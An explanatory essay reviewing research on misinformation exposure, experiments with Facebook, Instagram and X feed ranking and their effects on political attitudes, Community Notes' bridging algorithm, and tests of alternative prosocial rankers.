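Budak and colleagues argue that alarming figures about misinformation are usually reported without a total to compare them with. Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but their posts were about 0.004% of what Americans saw in the feed. Around the same election, 490 untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites. When researchers also counted television, fake news sites made up 0.1% of Americans' media consumption.

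Exposure is also very uneven. In 2016, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. If 1,000 users averaged five such exposures each, ten of them would see 400 each and the other 990 would see about one each.

Budak and colleagues argue that heavy consumers of misinformation mostly seek it out. When Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, its users' overall consumption of fringe content didn't noticeably fall, because they moved to similar sites. If demand drives exposure, changing how feeds are ranked will reduce exposure less than critics of ranking hope.

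Statistics on sharing can make misinformation look more common than it is, because what people share differs from what they read. Among links that Facebook users had shared publicly at least 100 times, 7.0% of clicks went to fake news sites, compared with 2.5% in representative data.

Most of these counts rely on lists of untrustworthy websites, which would not include the Chicago Tribune. So the sceptics can be right that such websites are a small part of most people's reading, and Allen and her colleagues can also be right that misleading stories about vaccines had a large effect.

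Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, reject both the claim that misinformation is too rare to matter and the claim that it has no effect on what people do. Its rarity on average is little reassurance about the people who see a great deal of it. One per cent of Facebook's American users is 2.3 million people, and a handful of them could do serious harm. Budak and colleagues share this concern, citing studies that link social media to hate crimes and civil unrest. They want platforms to report how much false and extreme content their heaviest consumers see, as well as how much the typical user sees. The effects of a single story tend to fade, but they have less time to fade in someone who sees 400 such stories.

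The sceptical evidence also comes mostly from the United States and western Europe, and Budak and colleagues expect exposure to be higher elsewhere. Where the government controls the press or few people trust the press, false posts have less competition. Platforms also put less effort into moderation in these countries. In 2020 Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content, but only 13% of that time was for content from outside the United States. As of 2021 it offered its service in 110 languages but had people reviewing posts in only 70. Researchers can't easily check the consequences because platforms have been withdrawing data, particularly in poorer countries, according to *Misinformed about misinformation*.

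The disagreement has since moved from how much misinformation there is to what it causes. Altay and Mercier (2026) argue in *Misinformation is a symptom* that people who refuse vaccines already distrust the authorities, and that this distrust makes false stories appealing. In their view, misinformation supplies a particular belief, such as that vaccines cause autism, but doesn't cause the refusal. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026) reply in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* that false stories can also increase the distrust that makes later ones believable.

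The vaccine experiments partly support Tay and colleagues. The researchers chose which headlines to show people, so existing distrust can't fully explain why participants became less willing to get vaccinated. On Facebook, though, people partly choose what they see, and those who already distrusted vaccines may have seen many of the worrying stories. If they had decided against the vaccine before reading them, multiplying views by the average effect would overstate how many people the stories put off.

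## Whether feeds change political attitudes

People who already dislike a political party may seek out posts that attack it, just as people who distrust vaccines may seek out worrying stories about them. A survey that finds more hostility among heavy users of social media therefore can't show that their feeds caused it. To find out, researchers have to change the feed and see whether attitudes follow. Their results depend a good deal on which attitude they measure, because "polarisation" can mean at least four things:

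| Outcome | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | How much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other |
| Opinions on issues | Where people stand on a question such as immigration, or how much it matters to them |
| Party identity | Which party people say they belong to, and how strongly |
| Segregation by viewpoint | How much of what people see comes from those who share their politics |

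A feed may change one political attitude without changing others. A lifelong Democrat could become more worried about crime and still vote for Democrats and dislike Republicans as much as before. Seeing more from the other side doesn't guarantee less hostility either. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) cites one field experiment in which it reduced polarisation and another in which it increased polarisation.

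### Filter bubbles and rabbit holes

Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" in a 2011 book of that name. He worried that software that learns people's tastes would show them only views they already held. The "rabbit hole" claim is that a recommender, usually YouTube's, gradually leads people from ordinary videos to extreme ones.

Filter bubbles and rabbit holes have not held up well as general descriptions of what ranking does. A short review by Gauthier and colleagues reports that studies of Google's search engine and of YouTube found little evidence of filter bubbles. In one of the YouTube studies, published in 2024, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues built automated accounts that first watched the same videos as real users. Some of these bots then kept copying what the users had watched, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations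 ended up with less partisan videos than those that kept copying users, the opposite of a rabbit-hole effect. The difference was larger for bots that had been copying heavy viewers of partisan material. The researchers ran the test after YouTube changed its recommender in 2019, so the results don't rule out a rabbit-hole effect in the earlier version.

Much of the political clustering among users comes from whom they follow, and ranking can strengthen or weaken it. When researchers moved Facebook users to a chronological feed in 2020, those users saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, so ranking had been narrowing the range of politics they saw. On X in 2023, ranking widened that range for Democrats, with conservative posts making up 9.3% of the political posts in their ranked feeds and 5.4% in their chronological feeds. However, X's ranker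 also boosted activists from users' own side.

Seeing mostly content from like-minded people may not harden anyone's opinions, either. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* describes another experiment from 2020, which reduced how much content Facebook users saw from people who agreed with them. Their political attitudes did not change.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

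Both experiments came out of a large collaboration between Meta and outside academics around the 2020 US presidential election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) describe the one most directly relevant to ranking in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. They replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for a random group of consenting users from 24 September to 23 December. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

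People on the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, political posts rose from about 13.5% of what they saw to 15.6%, and posts from untrustworthy sources rose from about 2.6% to 4.4%. Uncivil posts fell by almost half.

The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in affective polarisation, issue polarisation or political knowledge. This is strong evidence that returning to chronological feeds would not, by itself, soon make people think better of the other party. It is weaker evidence about quieter political periods, because the experiment ran through the end of a presidential campaign, when most people had already heard a lot about both parties and made up their minds.

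*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), a newer paper from the same collaboration, reports a test in the opposite direction. Researchers cut users' exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70% and again found no measurable effect on a long list of outcomes. If such sources supply 2.6 of every 100 posts, a cut of that size removes fewer than two of every 100, and many users might not notice. A misinformation researcher, writing in the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), warns that technology companies may use the paper to exonerate themselves. The paper would be a poor defence of ranking, because the experiment reduced posts from certain sources but didn't test how the feed should order everything else.

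### Meta's emergency measures

The ranked feed that Guess and colleagues used for comparison was not Facebook's usual one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking during the experiment, which Guess and colleagues hadn't reported. Meta wanted to make untrustworthy news less visible while false claims of voter fraud were spreading.

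Bagchi and colleagues analyzed a separate Facebook dataset of news links shared at least 100 times. After election day, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24%. They argue that this drop could account for a considerable part of the difference Guess and colleagues found between feeds, where the ranked feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one.

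A rough calculation shows how much. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had 59.1. If the emergency measures had lowered that number by 24% throughout the experiment, then without them it would have been

59.1 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 78.

The ranked feed would still have contained 22% less untrustworthy content, instead of 41% less. The two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and the period after election day covers only a little over half of the experiment, which suggests that 22% is too low. On the other hand, Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of false election stories may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

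The objection seriously weakens the claim that Facebook's ranker normally protects people from dubious sources, but it weakens the finding on attitudes less. The measures reduced untrustworthy content in the ranked feed, which made the two groups' feeds differ more in such content, and even this larger difference had no detectable effect on people's attitudes. If the measures also made the ranked feed less hostile, however, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually restrained ranked one. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened, because Meta hasn't published the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes.

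Courthouse News reported that *Science*, which had published the experiment, printed the criticism in 2024 with a reply from the original team. An accompanying editorial said the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal story. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in the original paper that a different alternative to the ranked feed might have given different results, but the criticism concerns the ranked feed itself.

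Bagchi and colleagues also worry more generally that a company aware of a study could improve its feed while the study runs, because platforms don't register changes to their rankers the way academics register their plans before an experiment.

### Turning X's ranker on and off

Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without X's cooperation because in 2023 any user could choose between the ranked feed and the chronological one. They recruited people through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on their assigned feed for seven weeks that summer. About a quarter of the 4,965 who finished were already using the chronological feed when the study began, so the researchers could switch a ranker on as well as off, which the Meta collaboration hadn't done.

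| | Began on chronological, stayed | Began on chronological, switched to ranked | Began on ranked, stayed | Began on ranked, switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority given to issues Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Find the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

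Switching the ranker on moved people towards Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. It raised the share who found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points, and the share with a negative view of Zelensky by 7.4 points. These estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points. To avoid singling out chance results, the researchers also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. People given the ranker scored 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on it, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21, which is a small effect but one that would rarely arise by chance.

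Switching the ranker off did not detectably change any of these opinions, even though three times as many people took part in that comparison. Neither switch detectably affected party identity or affective polarisation.

The content of the feeds may explain why opinions moved to the right. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more common. News organisations' posts appeared 58% less often and political activists' posts 27% more often. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranker favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company, so Musk's politics can't be the whole explanation.

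The change in opinion seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents. Democrats' views barely moved, though the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. Perhaps conservative posts mostly persuade people who are already open to them. If so, a ranker that amplified both sides' posts equally might push each side further in its own direction, and an average across all users would not show it.

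A feed could change what people think of Zelensky without changing how they feel about the two parties, perhaps because party loyalties often go back decades. By contrast, the investigations into Trump were in the news that summer, and many people were probably still deciding what to make of them.

### Accounts that stay followed

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain why switching the ranker on had an effect but switching it off didn't. For example, the ranker might show someone a post by a conservative activist, which they like before following the account. If they later return to the chronological feed, they will still see the activist's posts.

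The follow lists fit this account, since they changed detectably only when the ranker was switched on. The study's browser extension provides a better test because it recorded both of a user's feeds, including the one they weren't using. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those given the ranker for seven weeks had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who stayed on the chronological feed throughout, and 28% more by conservative activists. Switching the ranker off at that point would not have removed all of its influence.

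Following conservative accounts probably doesn't explain the whole change in opinion, however. The share of people who followed any such account rose by only 3.7 points, half the rise in the share who viewed Zelensky negatively. Posts that the ranker inserted from accounts they didn't follow may have changed some opinions directly.

Another possible explanation is that people who choose the chronological feed respond differently to what they read. The ranked feed is X's default, so anyone on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it. These users were somewhat older, more often white, better educated and more interested in hard news. The results held up when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on traits like these, but reweighting couldn't account for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

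### Why switching a ranker off may change nothing

Slashdot notes that Meta has cited the 2020 experiment to support its position that Facebook doesn't polarise Americans. The reasoning is that the ranker has no effect because switching it off changed nothing. That reasoning would have given the wrong answer on X, where switching the ranker off didn't change opinions but switching it on did.

The table suggests how this can happen. After seven weeks with the ranker, people answered much like those who had used it all along (42.5% and 43.3% on priorities, 40.9% and 41.0% on Zelensky). The two groups differed from the start, so the match may be partly coincidence. But if a ranker has most of its effect within weeks and that effect lasts, long-term users have already changed, and removing the ranker won't change them back. Finding no change after removal would therefore not show that the ranker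 had no effect.

The inference can also fail when switching feeds changes several things whose effects cancel out. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained less incivility but more politics and more untrustworthy content. Suppose the drop in incivility made people 2 degrees warmer towards the other party and the extra politics made them 2 degrees colder. The experiment would show no change even though both had an effect, and a better-designed feed could have reduced incivility without adding politics.

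Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* objects to using the chronological feed as a baseline. People joined groups and followed pages expecting a ranker to filter the posts. Without one, they see every post from every group alongside their friends' comments, and nothing limits accounts that post all day. Few people would design a feed like that, so the experiment can't show whether Facebook's ranker is worse than a good alternative.

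None of this proves that Facebook's ranker changed attitudes. The explanation based on followed accounts comes from another platform with a different ranker, and nobody has tested it on Facebook. A fair test would switch ranking on for people who had never had it, such as new users, and compare them with new users on a chronological feed.

Gauthier and colleagues cite two experiments in which people left Facebook altogether. One from 2018 reduced political polarisation. Another from 2020 seemed to reduce support for Trump, though that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. If the accounts people follow also affect their attitudes, leaving Facebook should have a larger effect than turning off ranking alone, because it removes both. But leaving also removes everything else on Facebook, including messages from friends and family, so these experiments can't show what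 ranking contributed.

### Moving only the hostile posts

By changing only one element of the feed, researchers can avoid effects that cancel each other out. Piccardi and colleagues did this on X with a browser extension and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. The journal version of their study is *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025).

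Each time a participant opened the "For You" feed, the extension sent the posts to an AI model, which checked the political ones for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile, and about one post in ten did. After three days of monitoring, the extension began rearranging some participants' feeds and left the rest unchanged for comparison.

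In an experiment with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts so far down the feed that participants saw 91% fewer of them. After a week, they rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than the comparison group did. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, the extension added about 11 hostile posts a day from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. Those participants rated the other party 2.48 degrees colder.

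The plausible range is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling, so either effect could be close to zero. The two results are more convincing together, because they go in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, and because ratings that people gave inside the feed during the week showed the same pattern. Democrats and Republicans responded alike. About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any change, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

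A 23% increase had as much effect as a 91% reduction. The added posts were more intensely hostile than the ones the extension pushed down, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, which may explain this. Either way, it would be a mistake to calculate an effect per post and multiply it by the number of posts on X.

Piccardi and colleagues measured only feelings towards the other party, which is one side of the gap that defines affective polarisation. They compare their effects with about three years of change in American attitudes. This gives a sense of scale but can mislead, because the effect must level off or fade at some point. A gain of 2.11 degrees every week would add up to 110 degrees in a year, on a 100-degree scale. The final survey came just one day after the experiment ended. Participants with calmer feeds felt less angry and sad while they scrolled, but that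 difference had gone by the final survey. *Down-ranking polarizing content lowers emotional temperature on social media* lists long-term effects among the things the team still plans to study.

Whether ranking hostile posts lower would make people use a platform less is less clear. The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. But according to ScienceBlog's account of the published version, people whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they reacted slightly more often to the posts they did see. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes. Any loss was probably small, but a company that sells advertising would want to know about it before making the change for everyone.

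The experiment shows that hostile posts make people's feelings colder, but not that X's ranker supplies more of these posts than another feed would. The best evidence that it does is the 2023 Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, which found more out-group animosity in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The ranker may have this effect indirectly, however. In Piccardi and colleagues' data, hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts, but political posts in general got more than other posts. A ranker could therefore spread hostility by favouring political posts.

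### Two results that seem to disagree

Two outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* interpret the X experiment differently. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, thinks it directly challenges the 2020 result from Facebook and Instagram. Walter Quattrociocchi, of Sapienza University in Rome, thinks it helps reconcile the mixed findings, because experiments that adjust whose views people see often have little effect, while this one, which targeted animosity, had a measurable effect.

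Quattrociocchi's reading seems the better one, and both results could be right. Guess and colleagues swapped one whole feed for another, while Piccardi and colleagues moved one kind of post within a feed. Even the drop in uncivil posts on Facebook isn't a close match for the drop in hostile posts on X, because incivility includes swearing about a referee but may not include a polite call for the other party's leaders to be jailed. The studies also differed in platform, year and participants, among other things. Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political.

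### From individuals to a whole society

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left everyone else's alone. Suppose the extension makes a woman's feed calmer for a week, but her brother's feed stays the same and he tells her some of the hostile things about the other party that the extension hid from her. If everyone's feed had changed, he would have had less to repeat. In that case, changing the whole platform would have a larger effect than the experiment measured.

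Milli and colleagues point out that the 2020 experiment also could not measure any effect of ranking on what people post, because both groups were reading posts by people who had already adapted to ranking.

People also act on what they believe about others. On Bluesky, an engagement-based feed led users to see their network as more hostile to the other party. A voter who thinks the other side hates them may excuse more from their own side even if their policy views don't change, and measures of people's own attitudes can miss this.

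Another limitation is that seven weeks or three months is short compared with the years people spend on a platform, although the Prosocial Ranking Challenge has since run a six-month test on three platforms. Nearly all the participants were also adults with established political views. No experiment here followed people as they formed their first political opinions in a ranked feed, and ranking may affect young people most.

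Not all of these gaps suggest greater harm. Colleagues, neighbours and other sources of news may offset the effect on a person who becomes 2 degrees colder after a week on X. Campaigners whom a ranker disadvantages may learn to use it, which would reduce its tilt. According to the Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, or about 24 points in total. Ranked feeds didn't exist for much of that time, so ranking can't have started the trend, though it may have added to it.

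Small changes in opinion can still matter in politics. If a few more people in every hundred turn against Ukraine's president, a senator deciding on military aid may notice, even if nobody has changed party. But the estimate from X applies to active users and shouldn't be generalized to the whole electorate, most of whom saw little or nothing of the feed.

A platform could learn more by changing the feed for whole communities. It might pick 200 towns at random, show everyone there fewer hostile posts, and compare them with 200 other towns after a year. Friends and relatives would mostly have the same kind of feed, and local politicians would have to write for it. The comparison would be less precise than one between thousands of individuals, because towns differ and 400 is not many. It would also miss any change in what national politicians and news outlets write, since they write for all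 the towns.

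## Ranking for something other than engagement

To show users fewer hostile posts, a platform has to rank posts on more than predicted engagement. Designers have mostly tried users' survey answers, scores for source quality, penalties for toxic posts, and bridging, which favours content that people who usually disagree with each other both rate highly.

The simplest method is to add another term to the engagement score. In the earlier example, which used X's August 2026 weights, the insult scored 0.27 and the friend's photo scored 0.10. Suppose a model also predicts a 60% chance that the user would call the photo worth their time, and a 20% chance for the insult. If this prediction has a weight of 1, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70 and the insult scores 0.27 + 0.20 = 0.47, so the photo ranks first. Any weight above about 0.43 would put the photo ahead.

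### Surveys, sources and toxicity scores

Much of what outsiders know about non-engagement signals comes from a one-day workshop where staff from seven large platforms met with academics to compare their experience. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual posts.

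A platform asks a small random sample of users a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Because the platform chooses whom to ask, activists can't flood the survey with answers the way they can flood a post with likes. But one company said its predicted and actual answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2, so the model is often wrong about a particular post. People who want an audience can also copy whatever the model has learned to associate with a yes, for example by making up inspiring stories if those score well.

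Companies can game their own surveys. People answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Would this post make people angry?" Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial decision to demote certain posts. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

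A platform can also score the source of a post. Facebook has scored websites by how much traffic they get from outside Facebook and by their position in the network of links between websites. A site that people visit only through the feed probably depends on it for income. Its owner could raise its score by buying visits and links, or by buying a respectable site that has gone out of business. Source scores would also have missed the Chicago Tribune's headline about the doctor and the vaccine.

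Toxicity classifiers score the text of a post, so they work even on a user's first post. But a writer can get past them by wording an insult politely. Platforms also learn from which posts users report or dismiss, and groups exploit this by reporting their opponents. Some companies cap the effect of reports or keep a trust score for each user.

### Why short tests mislead

Showing users better posts often lowers engagement at first. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed whose ranking formula had fewer quality terms, which mainly meant more clickbait and more links to pages full of ads. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than everyone else, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and passed that of the comparison group.

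Companies usually test a change for a week or two before deciding whether to launch it. Facebook would have kept the clickbait if it had relied on a test that short. These examples come from leaked documents and an executive's account, and companies may be more willing to discuss changes that benefited them. Even so, the examples weaken the assumption that a platform must choose between better posts and income.

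But retaining users is a different goal from improving their lives. The workshop's participants reported that changes to ranking seldom moved broad measures such as well-being or polarisation by more than 0.05 standard deviations, which is too little for most experiments to detect. They also had no agreed way to find the weights that would keep users longest, since testing many combinations would take many long experiments.

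### How Community Notes finds agreement

The best-documented case of bridging on a large platform is Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's, and X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The system ranks notes but does not reorder posts. X publishes the code and the ratings, and *Request a Note* (2025) used them to reproduce 99.7% of the notes' statuses.

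At first a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, date the switch to bridging to March 2022. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the feature's original name, explain the method, which they developed at Twitter. It counts a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts each rating like this:

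**predicted rating = general term + rater's term + note's term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)**

The general term reflects how readily people rate any note helpful, and the rater's term reflects how generous that person is. Each viewpoint is a position on a single scale with zero in the middle. If the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, the product of their positions raises the prediction, and if they are on opposite sides, it lowers it. The software adjusts all the numbers to fit the ratings as closely as possible, without any data on who is on the left or the right, and people who rate alike end up near each other on the scale.

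The note's own term measures the helpfulness that neither raters' generosity nor shared viewpoint explains. Only this term counts towards display, and in the 2022 version it had to reach 0.40.

Suppose the general term is 0.20, all raters are equally generous (so their term is 0), and their viewpoints are +1 or −1. Two notes each get 100 ratings:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters at +1 and at −1 | 90 and 10 | 50 and 50 |
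| "Helpful" among raters at +1 | 100% | 80% |
| "Helpful" among raters at −1 | 0% | 70% |
| "Helpful" overall | 90% | 75% |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Note's own term | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Displayed under the 84% rule | Yes | No |
| Displayed under bridging | No | Yes |

For Note A, the formula predicts 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.50 = 1 for raters at +1 and 0.20 + 0.30 − 0.50 = 0 for those at −1, which matches how they voted. Another thousand supporters at +1 would raise its overall approval to 99% but leave its own term at 0.30. The software also pulls every number towards zero, which this example leaves out. It pulls the note's term five times as hard as the viewpoints, so that term reflects only approval that viewpoints can't easily explain.

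In a survey experiment, Twitter users who saw notes chosen by this kind of bridging method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than users who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. In a later survey with new notes, the reduction from bridging was 26%.

An organised group could still cheat by rating like a varied crowd for months and then voting together. The 2022 version ignored raters whose early votes had matched the provisional outcome less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many unhelpful notes. Those filters removed roughly half of the ratings and must have excluded some honest raters with unusual judgement. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that a note is true, since both sides can like a false one. If one side resents a true note enough, it can keep that note off the post.

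### Late notes and missing notes

Waiting for agreement delays notes. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) covers about 30,000 notes on health posts. The first note was typically submitted 10.4 hours after the post, and a verdict took another 7.2 hours. But 87.9% of the notes never got a verdict, so readers never saw them. In *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*, De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) use a year of X's data to argue that the features that make people trust the system also limit it on polarising subjects. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that a displayed note can also disappear, because X recalculates its status as new ratings arrive.

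*Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, and an average of 6.25 hours for a post to get half its reposts. If the number of remaining reposts keeps halving at that rate, about 87% of reposts happen before the note appears. The delay matters because notes seem to reduce reposting once people can see them. One study found that reposts fell by 46% after a note went up.

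X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that the number of notes reaching "helpful" each day rose by 86% over the following year. In June 2026 their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes on display and used only 22% of the ratings, partly because it deletes drafts that raters dislike. The 86% rise is a before-and-after comparison, so AI may not account for all of it, but 42% of posts with a helpful note had notes only from AI.

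The writer can't start until users flag a post or ask about it. Half the posts in the largest pool it draws on were more than three hours old when they arrived, by which time nearly 30% of the reposts would have happened. People then have to rate the notes, and there aren't enough ratings. According to Arora and colleagues, the number of notes grew by 59% between late 2025 and early 2026 while the number of ratings stayed about the same, so ratings per note fell by 35%.

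Reusing notes would save some of that effort. Arora and colleagues looked at 340 claims that had received a helpful note on X and found 140 of them on Bluesky too. Nearly half of the matching Bluesky posts appeared after the note was ready. Their software for matching notes to posts is not yet reliable enough to run on its own, since more than a quarter of its matches were wrong.

### Five rankers on three platforms

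*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far of alternative formulas for ranking feeds. The researchers held a competition for new rankers, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. A browser extension applied the five rankers to Facebook, Reddit and X at once, from September 2024 to February 2025.

| Ranker | What it did | Participants |
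|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | 1,312 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | 1,400 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | 1,391 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that an AI model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value | 1,433 |
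| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests | 1,444 |
| Comparison group | Left the feed alone | 2,729 |

The first two use "bridging" to describe a post's tone. Only Diverse Approval uses it in the same sense as Community Notes, and it relied on an AI model to predict what each side would like rather than on people's actual ratings.

The five rankers, pooled as the researchers had planned, reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. Participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Their general trust in people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Only "Add News" (0.044 SD) and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (0.042 SD) individually had a statistically clear effect on polarisation, though the differences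 between rankers could be due to chance.

Time on X rose by 19 seconds a day, while time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds and on Reddit by 12. The team doesn't know why the platforms differed. The paper's subtitle describes reducing polarisation "without sacrificing engagement", which is true of X but generous for the other two, although a loss of 22 seconds might not matter much to Facebook.

People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. Two rankers, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, accounted for most of this, with declines of more than 0.06 SD each. The Ranking Challenge team suggests this could be because they hadn't tested the rankers on users beforehand, or because reading more about the other side is "kind of a downer". Both rankers also added posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow. The experiment found no clear effect on well-being, knowledge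 of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

The polarisation result could be due to chance. Stray and colleagues had ten main outcomes, and if none of them had truly changed, the chance of at least one passing the usual 5% test would be about 40%, assuming the outcomes were independent. The final survey drew 3,739 responses from a sample of 9,386, though people dropped out at similar rates in every group. Three of the five rankers also started late because of technical delays. In support of the result, all five estimates were in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had already shown on X that moving hostile posts can change feelings. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.11 in that experiment, but only the 1.5 figure measures the gap between the parties.

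One-off exercises, such as taking a quiz or talking to an opponent, reduce polarisation by an average of 5.4 degrees, but the effect wears off, whereas a ranker can run indefinitely. Stray and colleagues also expect a larger effect if a platform adopted one for everybody, because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones and because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. That is plausible, but some of them would learn to get a good score from the classifier by putting a compassionate opening line above the same attack.

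### When hiding toxic posts made people feel worse

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which hiding toxic posts worsened people's mental health. For six weeks, an extension hid any post or comment on Facebook, X and Reddit that a classifier estimated at least a third of readers would call toxic. Toxic material fell from 7.75% of what people saw to 0.05%, but an index of anxiety and depression symptoms rose by 0.15 SD.

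On the clinical questionnaires behind the index, anxiety rose by 0.7 points out of 21 and depression by 1.0 out of 27. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12 percentage points, from about 31%. The averages are the safer guide, because a one-point change can move someone past the cutoff for moderate symptoms.

To check whether any change to a feed would unsettle people, the researchers hid random posts for part of the comparison group, at about the same rate, and found no clear effect on symptoms. People who had toxic posts hidden did worse than those who had random posts hidden, by 0.20 SD, and were no more likely to say that their social media had changed.

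Loneliness may explain why symptoms rose. It increased by 0.34 SD, more than any other possible explanation the researchers measured. For example, the classifier counts a man's furious post about his landlord as toxic, but his sister may learn from that post that he is about to lose his flat. Consistent with this, symptoms rose more among people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary accounts close to them, and hardly at all among those who mostly used Reddit, where people gather around topics.

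The sample is small for a conclusion this surprising. The main analysis covers 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25 SD. The loneliness result is based on 342 survey answers from about 171 people, who each answered twice. When the researchers added answers from an earlier group who had been asked only at twelve weeks, the estimate fell to 0.21 SD. The same surveys measured both loneliness and symptoms, so the data can't show which came first.

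The Ranking Challenge found no such harm to well-being, and Piccardi and colleagues found that people felt less angry and sad while scrolling through calmer feeds. Those experiments mostly moved hostile posts down or diluted them, while this one removed nearly all toxic material, including comments from friends. A gentler method might avoid the harm, but nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

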